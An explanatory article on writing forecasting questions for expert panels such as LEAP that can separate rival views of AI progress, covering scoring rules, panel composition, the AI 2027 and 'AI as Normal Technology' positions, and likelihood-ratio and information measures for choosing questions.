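# Designing scenario questions for expert panels that separate rival views of AI progress

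## What expert panels are asked about AI progress

In forecasting, an expert panel is a group of people who answer the same questions about the future so that an organiser can compare and combine their answers. Over the past decade or so, researchers have asked thousands of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy analysts questions about AI, such as when machines will be able to do every task that people do, how much electricity AI will use in 2030, and how likely a catastrophe is. Some of these are scenario questions, which describe one or more possible futures and ask for a choice, a probability or a forecast within them. Policymakers use the answers for planning. The answers could also help to settle arguments between people with rival views of AI progress. A view here is an account of how the technology and its effects will develop, stated fully enough to give probabilities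 for observable events. If two views give different probabilities for the same event, then whether it happens is evidence for one view over the other.

Panel members with different views of AI progress often give similar answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast well, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, asked for the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, meaning those of 100 megawatts, at the end of 2030. The median expert said 92 gigawatts and the median superforecaster 86, compared with 36 in 2024, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think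 About the Future of AI Research* reports that the forecasters' written reasons differed. Some attributed the building boom and the high company valuations to a bubble, while others expected better AI agents to raise companies' revenue dramatically without any growth in staff.

In the same survey, the median expert expected entry-level people to remain about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040. Some respondents attributed this to AI and some to the wider economy. The two explanations imply different hiring shares once the economy improves, but a forecast of the share alone does not distinguish them.

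The opposite failure occurs when forecasters give different answers even though they agree about the future. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, dropped a question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposing ways, so two people who expected the same classrooms could have given very different numbers. Other surveys have had problems with wording and interpretation too. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, got median dates almost seventy years apart from two descriptions of machines taking over human work, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its published account of what the answers to a three-scenario question meant.

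### Questions, resolution and scores

A forecasting question asks about something that an observer can check later, usually by a fixed date. LEAP uses three kinds. For an event, panel members give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles; the 25th percentile is the value that a forecaster thinks the true figure has a one in four chance of falling below. For example, the median expert's three values for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%. Occasionally the organisers ask only for a single best estimate.

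Resolution criteria are the written rules organisers use to decide a question's answer after its date has passed, and small details of their wording matter a good deal. LEAP's ninth survey, which closed on June 10, 2026, asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered that no foreign national should have access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because the models were already out and the criterion was about release. Someone who had expected governments to step in could fairly feel vindicated and still get no credit. Criteria that nobody can bend afterwards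 will sometimes exclude the kind of event people had in mind.

The LEAP organisers resolve questions using published data or commissioned research if they can. Otherwise, they plan to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the true value. A third method, which Murphy and colleagues had not yet used in the first three surveys, rewards forecasters according to how their answers compare with other people's. It suits questions whose true answer will never be known, but the reward then depends on the panel's answers rather than directly on what happens.

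With a resolved answer in hand, the organisers can score the forecasts. The Brier score, which LEAP uses for probabilities, is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores:

(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens, and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not.

The logarithmic rule takes the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and uses its negative logarithm as the penalty. The same 80% forecast scores:

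−ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 if the event happens, and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 if it does not.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a logarithmic penalty of 4.61, which grows without limit as the mistaken forecast nears 100%. The logarithmic rule is also convenient for comparing views, because the gap between two forecasters' penalties depends only on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. For example, 80% against 40% produces the same gap as 2% against 1%.

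Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. For percentile forecasts, LEAP uses a rule with lopsided penalties. At the 25th percentile, a guess that is one unit too high is penalized three times as much as a guess that is one unit too low, and at the 75th the reverse is true. But if the money goes mostly to the top few scorers, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating and hoping to be lucky, a problem that Murphy and colleagues acknowledge.

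### Who sits on the panels

LEAP began in June 2025. Across its first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 119 from AI policy and think tanks, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The organisers looked for people a policymaker would plausibly consult, such as highly cited researchers, staff who had worked on leading models, and economists who study technology. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

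Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, with a space under each for written reasons. The organisers tell experts to expect 30 to 40 minutes, but the median expert spent 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy and for the best reasons. The organisers plan to run a survey every month for at least three years, though the ninth closed about a year after the first opened. They also plan to repeat some questions yearly. They first did so in the eighth survey, in spring 2026, with a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

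Differences between the people who accept an invitation and those who decline can skew any such panel. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a philosophical and social movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, compared with 14% of the people invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories were 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the main results barely changed. This suggests that differences in the traits they measured had little effect on the results, but economists with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to accept than others of the same age and background.

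A panel meant to separate rival views needs enough holders of each view more than it needs a representative average, and professional labels are a poor guide to who holds which view. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared its four expert groups pair by pair on each question, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Superforecasters and experts were indistinguishable in 69% of forecasts. Yet individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected a tenth or less. The Institute plans to look for "schools of thought" by grouping people whose answers go together, which seems more promising than sorting them by employer.

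The other long-running source is a set of much larger but shallower surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team wrote individually in 2023 to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 15% took part. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the survey, and their payment does not depend on accuracy.

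AI Impacts has enough respondents to test several wordings of one question on comparable groups, and it gives most questions to a random 5% to 50% of them. LEAP has a few hundred experts, which leaves less room for such experiments, but it collects written reasons, surveys the same people repeatedly, and scores their answers.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers draw on first-hand knowledge of the technical work but may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace's main check is for a different bias, the over-representation of people worried about AI. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else, so worried respondents are probably not driving that figure. The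 check does little to rule out a bias toward optimists, since anyone who publishes at a leading AI venue has already committed a career to the field.

### Two senses of separating views

A question can separate rival views in two ways. People who hold the views may answer it differently today, or its outcome may later favour one view because it was clearly more probable under that view than under its rival. Designers easily confuse the two, but a question can do either without the other.

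This table uses the disagreement over data centres as an example, with invented questions and numbers. The payoff view is that AI revenue will grow enough to justify the construction. The bubble view is that construction has outpaced any revenue likely to arrive, and that a correction is coming.

| Question | Payoff view | Bubble view | Do answers differ today? | Will the outcome favour one view? |
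|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the five largest data-centre operators together report lower construction spending for 2028 than for 2027? | 15% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Will today's spending on AI data centres prove worthwhile in the long run? | 85% | 20% | Yes | No |
| What is your median forecast of world hyperscale capacity at the end of 2030? | 90 GW | 90 GW | No | Quite possibly |
| Will any new hyperscale data centre open in 2027? | 99% | 99% | No | No |

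Either answer to the question about construction spending would be evidence for one of the two views. A fall in spending is four times as probable under the bubble view as under the payoff view. If spending does not fall, that is weaker evidence for the payoff view, since the probability of that outcome is 85% under the payoff view and 40% under the bubble view.

Asking whether AI spending will prove worthwhile divides the panel but can't show which side is right, because the question has no date and no rule for deciding the answer. In 2035, both sides will be able to say they were right. A distant date causes much the same problem even when the rule is clear. LEAP's ninth survey asked about the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. The answers may show where experts disagree now, but unless a catastrophe comes early, nobody will be able to use the outcome to choose between their views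 for decades.

Like the near-certain question about a new data centre, a question about an impressive AI result can fail to separate rival views if both sides already expect that result. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published forecasts of whether AI would speed up AI research. Both experts and superforecasters judged that AI systems beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a person about a day, would do little to change their views, since many of them already expected it by 2027. Success on open-ended, month-long research projects would have changed both groups' views.

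On the remaining question, about capacity, the two sides give the same answer, but the outcome may still help to decide between them. Suppose both give a median of 90 gigawatts. Holders of the payoff view see only a 5% chance of less than 70, while holders of the bubble view put it at 25% because they think a crash could leave projects half-built. A total below 70 gigawatts would then be five times as probable on the bubble view. The median hides this difference because it doesn't show how widely each forecast is spread. If the organisers had also asked for the 25th percentile, as LEAP usually does, the two sides would have given visibly different answers.

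A forecast on a yes-or-no question is a single probability, so if two people both say 30%, no outcome can favour one forecast over the other. An outcome can still favour one person's view if either of them gave a number that sounded reasonable without working out what their view implies, or moved their number towards what others were saying. Panel members with half an hour for six questions probably do this often, and the organiser cannot detect it from the answers alone. To detect it, the organiser needs a written statement of each view, with its probabilities worked out before the panel sees the question.

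## Stating the rival views so that they predict different things

To be useful to a panel, a view has to be stated as a list of predictions. Each prediction names an event or quantity that outsiders can observe, a date, and the probability that people who hold the view would give. Almost all authors who write about the future of AI instead tell stories or argue for principles, which the panel's designer has to turn into predictions.

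*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the most detailed story, month by month. A fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, by December 2027. The story gives many dates and figures, but some are of little use to a panel. In October 2027, for instance, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, while unemployment has risen by 1% in a year and is still within its historic range. No statistical office publishes the first figure. Unemployment figures come out monthly, but people who think AI will change the economy slowly would also expect unemployment to stay within its historic range, so this forecast would not separate the two views even if the story came true exactly. A better forecast would name a published series that should change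 if AI did that much remote work, such as American employment in customer support and bookkeeping, and add a threshold, a date and a probability.

A story only tells what happens, so the authors have to supply the probability. On episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster and one of the five authors, recalled that the team had given perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. He added that any single detail of this sort will be unlikely. A panel that counted correct details would mark the authors down even if events went broadly as the story describes.

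Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set out the best-known alternative two weeks later in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that a new method matters only after companies have built products on it, users have learned to work with them, and organisations and laws have adapted, and that each stage can go only so fast. They call this the median outcome but did not try to assign probabilities. The essay makes two specific predictions, without dates. It says that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

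The third text, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), comes partly from the same people and announced a research organisation, STABL, and its outlook. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society.

### Three disputes inside "fast or slow"

Someone who holds this last position could honestly answer either way if a panel asked whether AI progress will be fast or slow. The question combines three separate issues: how fast capabilities grow, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much a given capability changes the economy.

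| | Growth of capabilities | Speed-up of AI research | Effect of a given capability on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks | 1.5 times in early 2026, 4 times in March 2027, 50 times in September 2027 | Limited through 2027, then upheaval within a few years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Possibly rapid; the thesis does not depend on it | Full automation of research is a long way off, and would not remove the outside limits on AI | Slow, over decades |
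| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Fast, especially on tasks with easily checked answers | An open question to measure; agents cannot yet do open-ended research | Slow, at the pace of institutions |

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, made a related distinction in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He separated bottlenecks that hold back AI itself, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that hold back automation of the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. The *AI 2027* team mainly objects to arguments about the first kind, because they think smarter AI researchers would get more out of the same computers.

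The dates in *AI 2027* depend most on how much AI speeds up research. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, revised its model and pushed back the full automation of coding by about three to five years. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes a significant part of the delay to lower estimates of how much AI helps research before that point. A single judgment of overall pace can hide a shortfall in the research speed-up. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, the team judged that AI overall had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that the research speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted level.

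Entries about the speed-up need careful wording. In *AI 2027*, a multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it, counting only better algorithms. Since more computing power accounts for the other half of progress, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a fourfold speed-up in algorithms only about doubles the overall rate. The same person could therefore answer "four" or "two" when asked how much AI will accelerate AI progress. Nobody can observe how much the company would have done without AI, so the panel needs a substitute that outsiders can check. One candidate is a series of tests on long, messy tasks run by STABL's founders. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. A question could ask whether reviewers will accept such papers by a set date.

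In the economic dispute, the sides disagree even about the present. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to people citing ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months as proof of rapid adoption. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Similarly, most American doctors in one survey used AI, but only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Asking whether "most doctors" will use AI by 2028 would not separate the two sides, but asking what share will use it for diagnosis might.

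Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing parts of the two views may produce an incoherent one, because they regard the views as different accounts of cause and effect. This is a fair warning to anyone inventing a compromise view, but a designer can still write separate questions for each dispute. The 2026 position shows that people can coherently expect capabilities to advance quickly and their effects to follow slowly.

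### What both sides expect until 2029

In July 2025, Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out what the two sides agreed on. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen co-wrote it.

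Much of it concerns "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides think that AI will spread through the economy fairly gradually before strong AGI exists, and that the results will not be normal at all if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. This leaves them much less to dispute about economics, and much of their disagreement is about whether strong AGI will arrive soon. That question is still partly economic, because Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would require a long feedback loop with the real world, which is slow for the same reasons that adoption is slow.

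Both sides think that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems may match or beat expert humans on all the benchmarks (standard tests) that the developers cited for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also think the world in early 2029 will probably still look basically as it did in 2025, without strong AGI and with people doing most jobs. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

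After that, their forecasts diverge. The *AI 2027* team think AI will become reliable at such errands plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

A question that resolves before 2029 cannot favour either side if both give the outcome the same probability. If AI topped those benchmarks by the end of 2028, the participants would have no reason to change their minds, since they already disagree about what the scores mean. *AI 2027* treats some of the benchmarks, including the RE-Bench research tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that high scores are weak evidence of whether AI can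 do the job.

Two sides can agree that something is unlikely and still give it very different probabilities. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Suppose they gave its arrival by then a 30% chance and the other side gave it 2%. If it did arrive, that would nearly settle which view was right, because the first view made it fifteen times as probable. But it is far more likely not to arrive, and the second view makes that only 1.4 times as probable as the first does (98% against 70%), so the panel would most likely learn very little after waiting three years.

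Designers who don't want to wait until the 2030s therefore have to look for earlier signs, probably in the dispute about AI research. One would be success on the month-long research projects that would have changed the minds of both groups in METR's study. Designers should also check that the period of agreement still holds when their panel starts, because forecasts change. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published *AI 2027*, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the same group reported dates slightly earlier than the group's previous forecast.

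### Errors in stating a view

Opponents often misstate a view, even when they mean well. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor called Alexander's long reply to them, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a good-faith effort that mostly talked past them. Alexander had treated recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI, as a crux, meaning an event whose outcome would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they think that limits outside the technology would still apply. A designer who took their view from Alexander's reply might record self-improvement as refuting it. They think it would only make them more likely to be wrong, which calls for a smaller change in the probabilities.

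The remedy is for holders of each view to write or correct their own entries. The joint statement is a good model. Carlini talked to both sides and wrote a first draft, which the others rewrote several times until they were satisfied that it represented them. Secondhand remarks need the same check. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* reported that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That is nearly an ideal entry because it gives an event and a date, but Narayanan would have to confirm it and say what counts as "fairly general".

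A view may also be so loose that it fits every outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. The opposing view has loose versions too. The AI Futures Project affirms in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that superintelligence will eventually arrive and might arrive soon, a claim that could not be proved wrong in any particular year.

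To tighten such a view, the designer can list all the possible outcomes of a question and ask the holder for probabilities that add up to 100%, so that giving more to one outcome means giving less to another. It also helps to ask which outcome would count as failure. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say their view has failed or is no longer useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade.

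They might resist the rest of the exercise. When the *AI 2027* team ask them to describe 2035 or 2045, they answer that dated scenarios make sense only within the *AI 2027* worldview, because people and institutions can still choose very different futures. This is a reasonable objection to writing a long scenario. It is less persuasive against giving a probability, since they can account for uncertainty about people's choices by giving 40% instead of 90%. They already say that 2027 will look pretty much like 2025, which implies numbers for employment and growth. If they still declined to give a figure, the designer should leave that entry out of the comparison rather than guess.

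The last common error is to read the most likely scenario as a median forecast. In a note they added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for AGI, and that their medians were later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is a 75% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested thinking of the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

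Several newspapers nevertheless compared the old modal year with newer figures based on medians, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

The dates in a scenario's story can differ from the forecast of the people who hold the view, so a designer should ask holders for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and ignore the story's dates. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives both. Its story has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, but its median forecast is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. That forecast assumes that an AI able to outdo the best human programmers arrives in March 2027. If a holder gives that a 20% chance, and a 50% chance of superintelligence by April 2028 if it happens, this route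 contributes only 10 percentage points to the unconditional probability of superintelligence by April 2028, which is the figure the designer should list.

Holders of each view should sign the finished list before any results arrive. The signed copy should give each question's exact wording and resolution criteria, the probability and any condition attached to it, a date and a name. The name is needed because people who share a broad view can make very different forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035, so *AI 2027* had no single forecast for 2032.

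The reaction to GPT-5 illustrates the trouble with settling what each view predicts after the event. Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged after the model's release, apparently in part because disappointed readers took the release as support for the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor told them it was not, since the thesis was about the speed of AI's effects and not about whether capabilities would stall. Less scrupulous authors could have accepted the credit, and without a signed list of predictions it would have been hard to prove them wrong.

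## Measuring how well a question separates two views

Once the holders of two views have signed their lists of probabilities, a designer can calculate, before any panel sees a question, how strongly its outcome is likely to favour one view over the other. Suppose people who hold View 1 give question A a 90% chance of resolving yes, and people who hold View 2 give it 30%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an outcome under one view divided by its probability under the other. It is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 in favour of View 1 for a yes and 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 in favour of View 2 for a no, so a no would be stronger evidence.

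Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of opinion:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An organiser with no preference starts at odds of 1 to 1, or a weight of 0.5 on each view. A yes moves the odds to 3 to 1, or a weight of 0.75 on View 1. A no moves them to 1 to 7, or a weight of 0.125. Someone who began by favouring View 2 at 4 to 1 would multiply their odds by the same factors but end up with different odds. So people who disagree about which view is right can still agree on how strong a piece of evidence was.

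### Expected information

The organiser has to choose questions before knowing the answers, and so has to compare them by their average effect over the possible answers. With equal starting weights, the probability of a yes to question A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the probability of a no is 0.4. The weight on View 1 would become 0.75 after a yes and 0.125 after a no, so its average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as the starting weight. This is true of every question, because anyone who expected the evidence to favour View 1 ought to favour it already. Questions differ in how much uncertainty their answers remove on average.

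Entropy measures that uncertainty. For an organiser who gives a weight w to one view and 1 − w to the other, it is:

H(w) = −w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂ (1 − w)

The unit is the bit. Even weights have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has none. For question A, the entropy is 0.811 after a yes and 0.544 after a no. The expected information is the starting entropy minus the average of what remains:

1 − (0.6 × 0.811 + 0.4 × 0.544) ≈ 0.30 bits

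A question yields the full bit only if its outcome is certain under one view and impossible under the other. Question A yields about 0.3 bits.

The designer can calculate the same figure by starting from the answer instead of the views. For someone who doesn't know which view is right, a yes has a 60% chance, and the entropy of the answer is 0.971 bits. For someone who does know, the entropy is 0.469 bits if View 1 is right and 0.881 if View 2 is, an average of 0.675. The difference is 0.30 bits. This version is useful when writing questions because it describes a good one: the answer is hard to predict without knowing which view is right and easy to predict once you know.

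The calculation extends to three or more views, but a question can have a high total because it separates the first view from the other two, without separating those two from each other. The designer should therefore also do the calculation for each pair.

Statisticians have chosen laboratory experiments along these lines for decades. In 1967 George Box and William Hill proposed that a researcher with several rival models, say of a chemical reaction, should run the experiment with the largest expected fall in entropy, update the weights, and choose again. (They used an upper bound on the fall, which is easier to compute.) Most models have adjustable parts, so a model that seems to predict a different result may fit the actual one well after adjustment. In 1975 Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov therefore looked for experiments where the rival model would still be far off even after the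 best possible adjustment.

People can also adjust their views of AI progress to fit outcomes they didn't expect. Before relying on a gap between 90% and 30%, the designer can ask each side how it would explain the outcome it thinks improbable. If holders of the bubble view would explain continued construction by saying that the crash is merely late, the question separates the views less well than the gap suggests.

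Sometimes a view doesn't naturally lead to a prediction on a question. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a joint project among proponents of rival theories of consciousness, describes how a theory that an experiment does not directly test may need extra assumptions to produce a prediction, which its proponents then hold with low confidence. Researchers looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can also be pushed towards peripheral matters. If a designer presses Narayanan and Kapoor to forecast an AI research multiplier, they may give a number, but it could be a poor guide to what their view implies.

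### Why dramatic events make poor questions

Question B asks about an alarming and unlikely event. People who hold View 1 give it a 2% chance, and people who hold View 2 give it 0.1%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the weight on View 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.95. But the chance of a yes is only about 1%, and a no lowers the weight from 0.500 to 0.495. The expected information is under 0.008 bits, so question A provides nearly forty times as much.

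This table adds the earlier invented examples about data centres and strong AGI. The ratio for a yes favours the view that gave the higher probability, and the ratio for a no favours the other.

| Question | Probability of a yes under the two views | Likelihood ratio for a yes | Likelihood ratio for a no | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% and 30% | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Data-centre construction spending falls in 2028 | 60% and 15% | 4 | 2.1 | 0.16 |
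| Strong AGI arrives before 2029 | 30% and 2% | 15 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Hyperscale capacity is below 70 gigawatts at the end of 2030 | 25% and 5% | 5 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| B | 2% and 0.1% | 20 | 1.02 | 0.008 |

The ratio for a yes is a bad guide to how useful a question is. Question B has the highest ratio but the lowest expected information, because a yes is unlikely under both views. If its two probabilities were 80% and 4%, the ratio would still be 20, but the expected information would rise to 0.50 bits.

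A question's average information can also be much higher than what its most likely answer provides. Most of the 0.12 bits for strong AGI comes from the 16% chance of a yes, while a no is far more likely and yields only 0.02 bits. An organiser who needs to learn something by a given date might prefer the spending question even if the averages were equal.

Another weakness of rare events is that nobody can estimate their probabilities well. If the holders of View 2 had said 1% instead of 0.1%, the ratio for question B would fall from 20 to 2, and few people could justify choosing one of those probabilities over the other. Changing question A's 30% to 31% would hardly affect its ratio.

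An alarming event may still deserve monitoring for policy reasons. To separate views, though, the designer does better to ask about a milder or earlier version that one side thinks fairly likely, such as a smaller loss, a lower threshold, or a report of a near miss.

### Ten questions that share a cause

Designers usually ask several questions, and it is tempting to add up their information. That works only roughly, and only when the outcomes are independent once a view is taken as given. Ten independent questions like A would yield about 0.95 bits, nearly enough to decide between the views. (The total can't reach ten times 0.30, because the organiser had only one bit of uncertainty to remove.)

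Now suppose that all ten questions ask about consequences of the investment boom, such as chip sales, construction spending, data-centre capacity and company valuations. The boom has a 90% chance of continuing under View 1 and a 30% chance under View 2, and every question resolves yes if it continues and no if it doesn't. The ten answers together then provide 0.30 bits of information, the same as one answer. After ten yeses, an organiser who multiplied the ratios would report odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of View 1, when the correct odds are 3 to 1.

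Real questions overlap less. If each one matches the state of the boom 95% of the time, with independent errors, one question provides 0.23 bits and ten together provide at most 0.30 bits, because they provide information about the views only through the boom.

To find how much two questions overlap, the designer can ask someone who holds a view to assume that it is right and that the first question has resolved yes, and then ask whether the answer to the second would change. The two sides may reply differently. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, describes two such people. One thinks in terms of a general "institutional competence" and finds two questions redundant. The other sees the government's effectiveness in each crisis as a separate matter and needs both. After choosing one question, the designer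 should pick the next by how much it adds to the first, even if another question scores higher alone.

### Value of information and value of discrimination

So far the aim has been to learn which view predicts better. Often the dispute is about one large question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and nobody can wait for the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore measures how much the answer to a nearer question would change someone's forecast of the larger one. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, write U for the larger, "ultimate" question and c for the possible crux. The value of information (VOI) is:

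VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

Here P(U|c) is the person's probability for U if c happens, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q equals the improvement in expected logarithmic score from forecasting p instead of q when p is correct. VOI averages that improvement over the question's two answers. It is the same quantity as the expected information above, with U in place of "View 1 is right".

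Suppose Ann, who is worried about AI, gives a catastrophe a 25% chance. She gives the crux 50%, and would go to 40% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. Ben gives a catastrophe 1% and the crux 20%, and would go to 4% or to 0.25%. Ann's VOI is 0.091 bits and Ben's is 0.012. The comparison is unfair to Ben, who is so sure already that nothing could teach him much. His entropy on U is only 0.081 bits, against Ann's 0.811. The percent-of-maximum form corrects for this:

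percent-of-maximum VOI = VOI / H(P(U))

The denominator is what a person would gain from learning the answer to U. Learning the answer to Ann's crux would give Ann 11% of her gain from learning U, and would give Ben 15% of his.

VOI can be high for both people without bringing them any closer together. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much of their disagreement the answer should remove. McCaslin and colleagues define disagreement as what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For Ann's probability a and Ben's probability b, that is:

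D = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

The calculation compares the disagreement now with the disagreement expected once c has resolved:

VOD = D(now) − [p × D(if c) + (1 − p) × D(if not c)]

The percent-of-maximum form divides VOD by D(now), the current disagreement. The two people usually also disagree about how likely the crux c is, so p is calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. Ann's odds on the crux are 1 and Ben's are 1/4, so the mean is 1/2 and p is 1/3. Their disagreement is 1.21 bits now, and would be 1.44 if the crux happened and 0.53 if it didn't. The expected disagreement is 0.84 bits, so the VOD is 0.37 bits, or 31% of the current disagreement.

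A crux can also push people apart. Suppose Ben thinks the event is 80% likely but irrelevant to catastrophe, so he stays at 1% either way. Ann's VOI is unchanged, but the expected gap between them grows from 24 percentage points to 29, so the VOD is negative. A designer therefore can't rely on Ann's VOI alone to choose questions that would narrow the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a public calculator for both measures and a free software package, *voivod*. One version of the package's VOI function needs three answers from each person, P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), and another also takes P(U|not c). The fourth can be calculated from the other three because P(U) is the weighted average of the two conditional probabilities. This calculation only works if P(U) is at least P(c) × P(U|c). Forecasters in the Institute's surveys often broke this rule at first, and the survey software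 prompted them to revise their answers.

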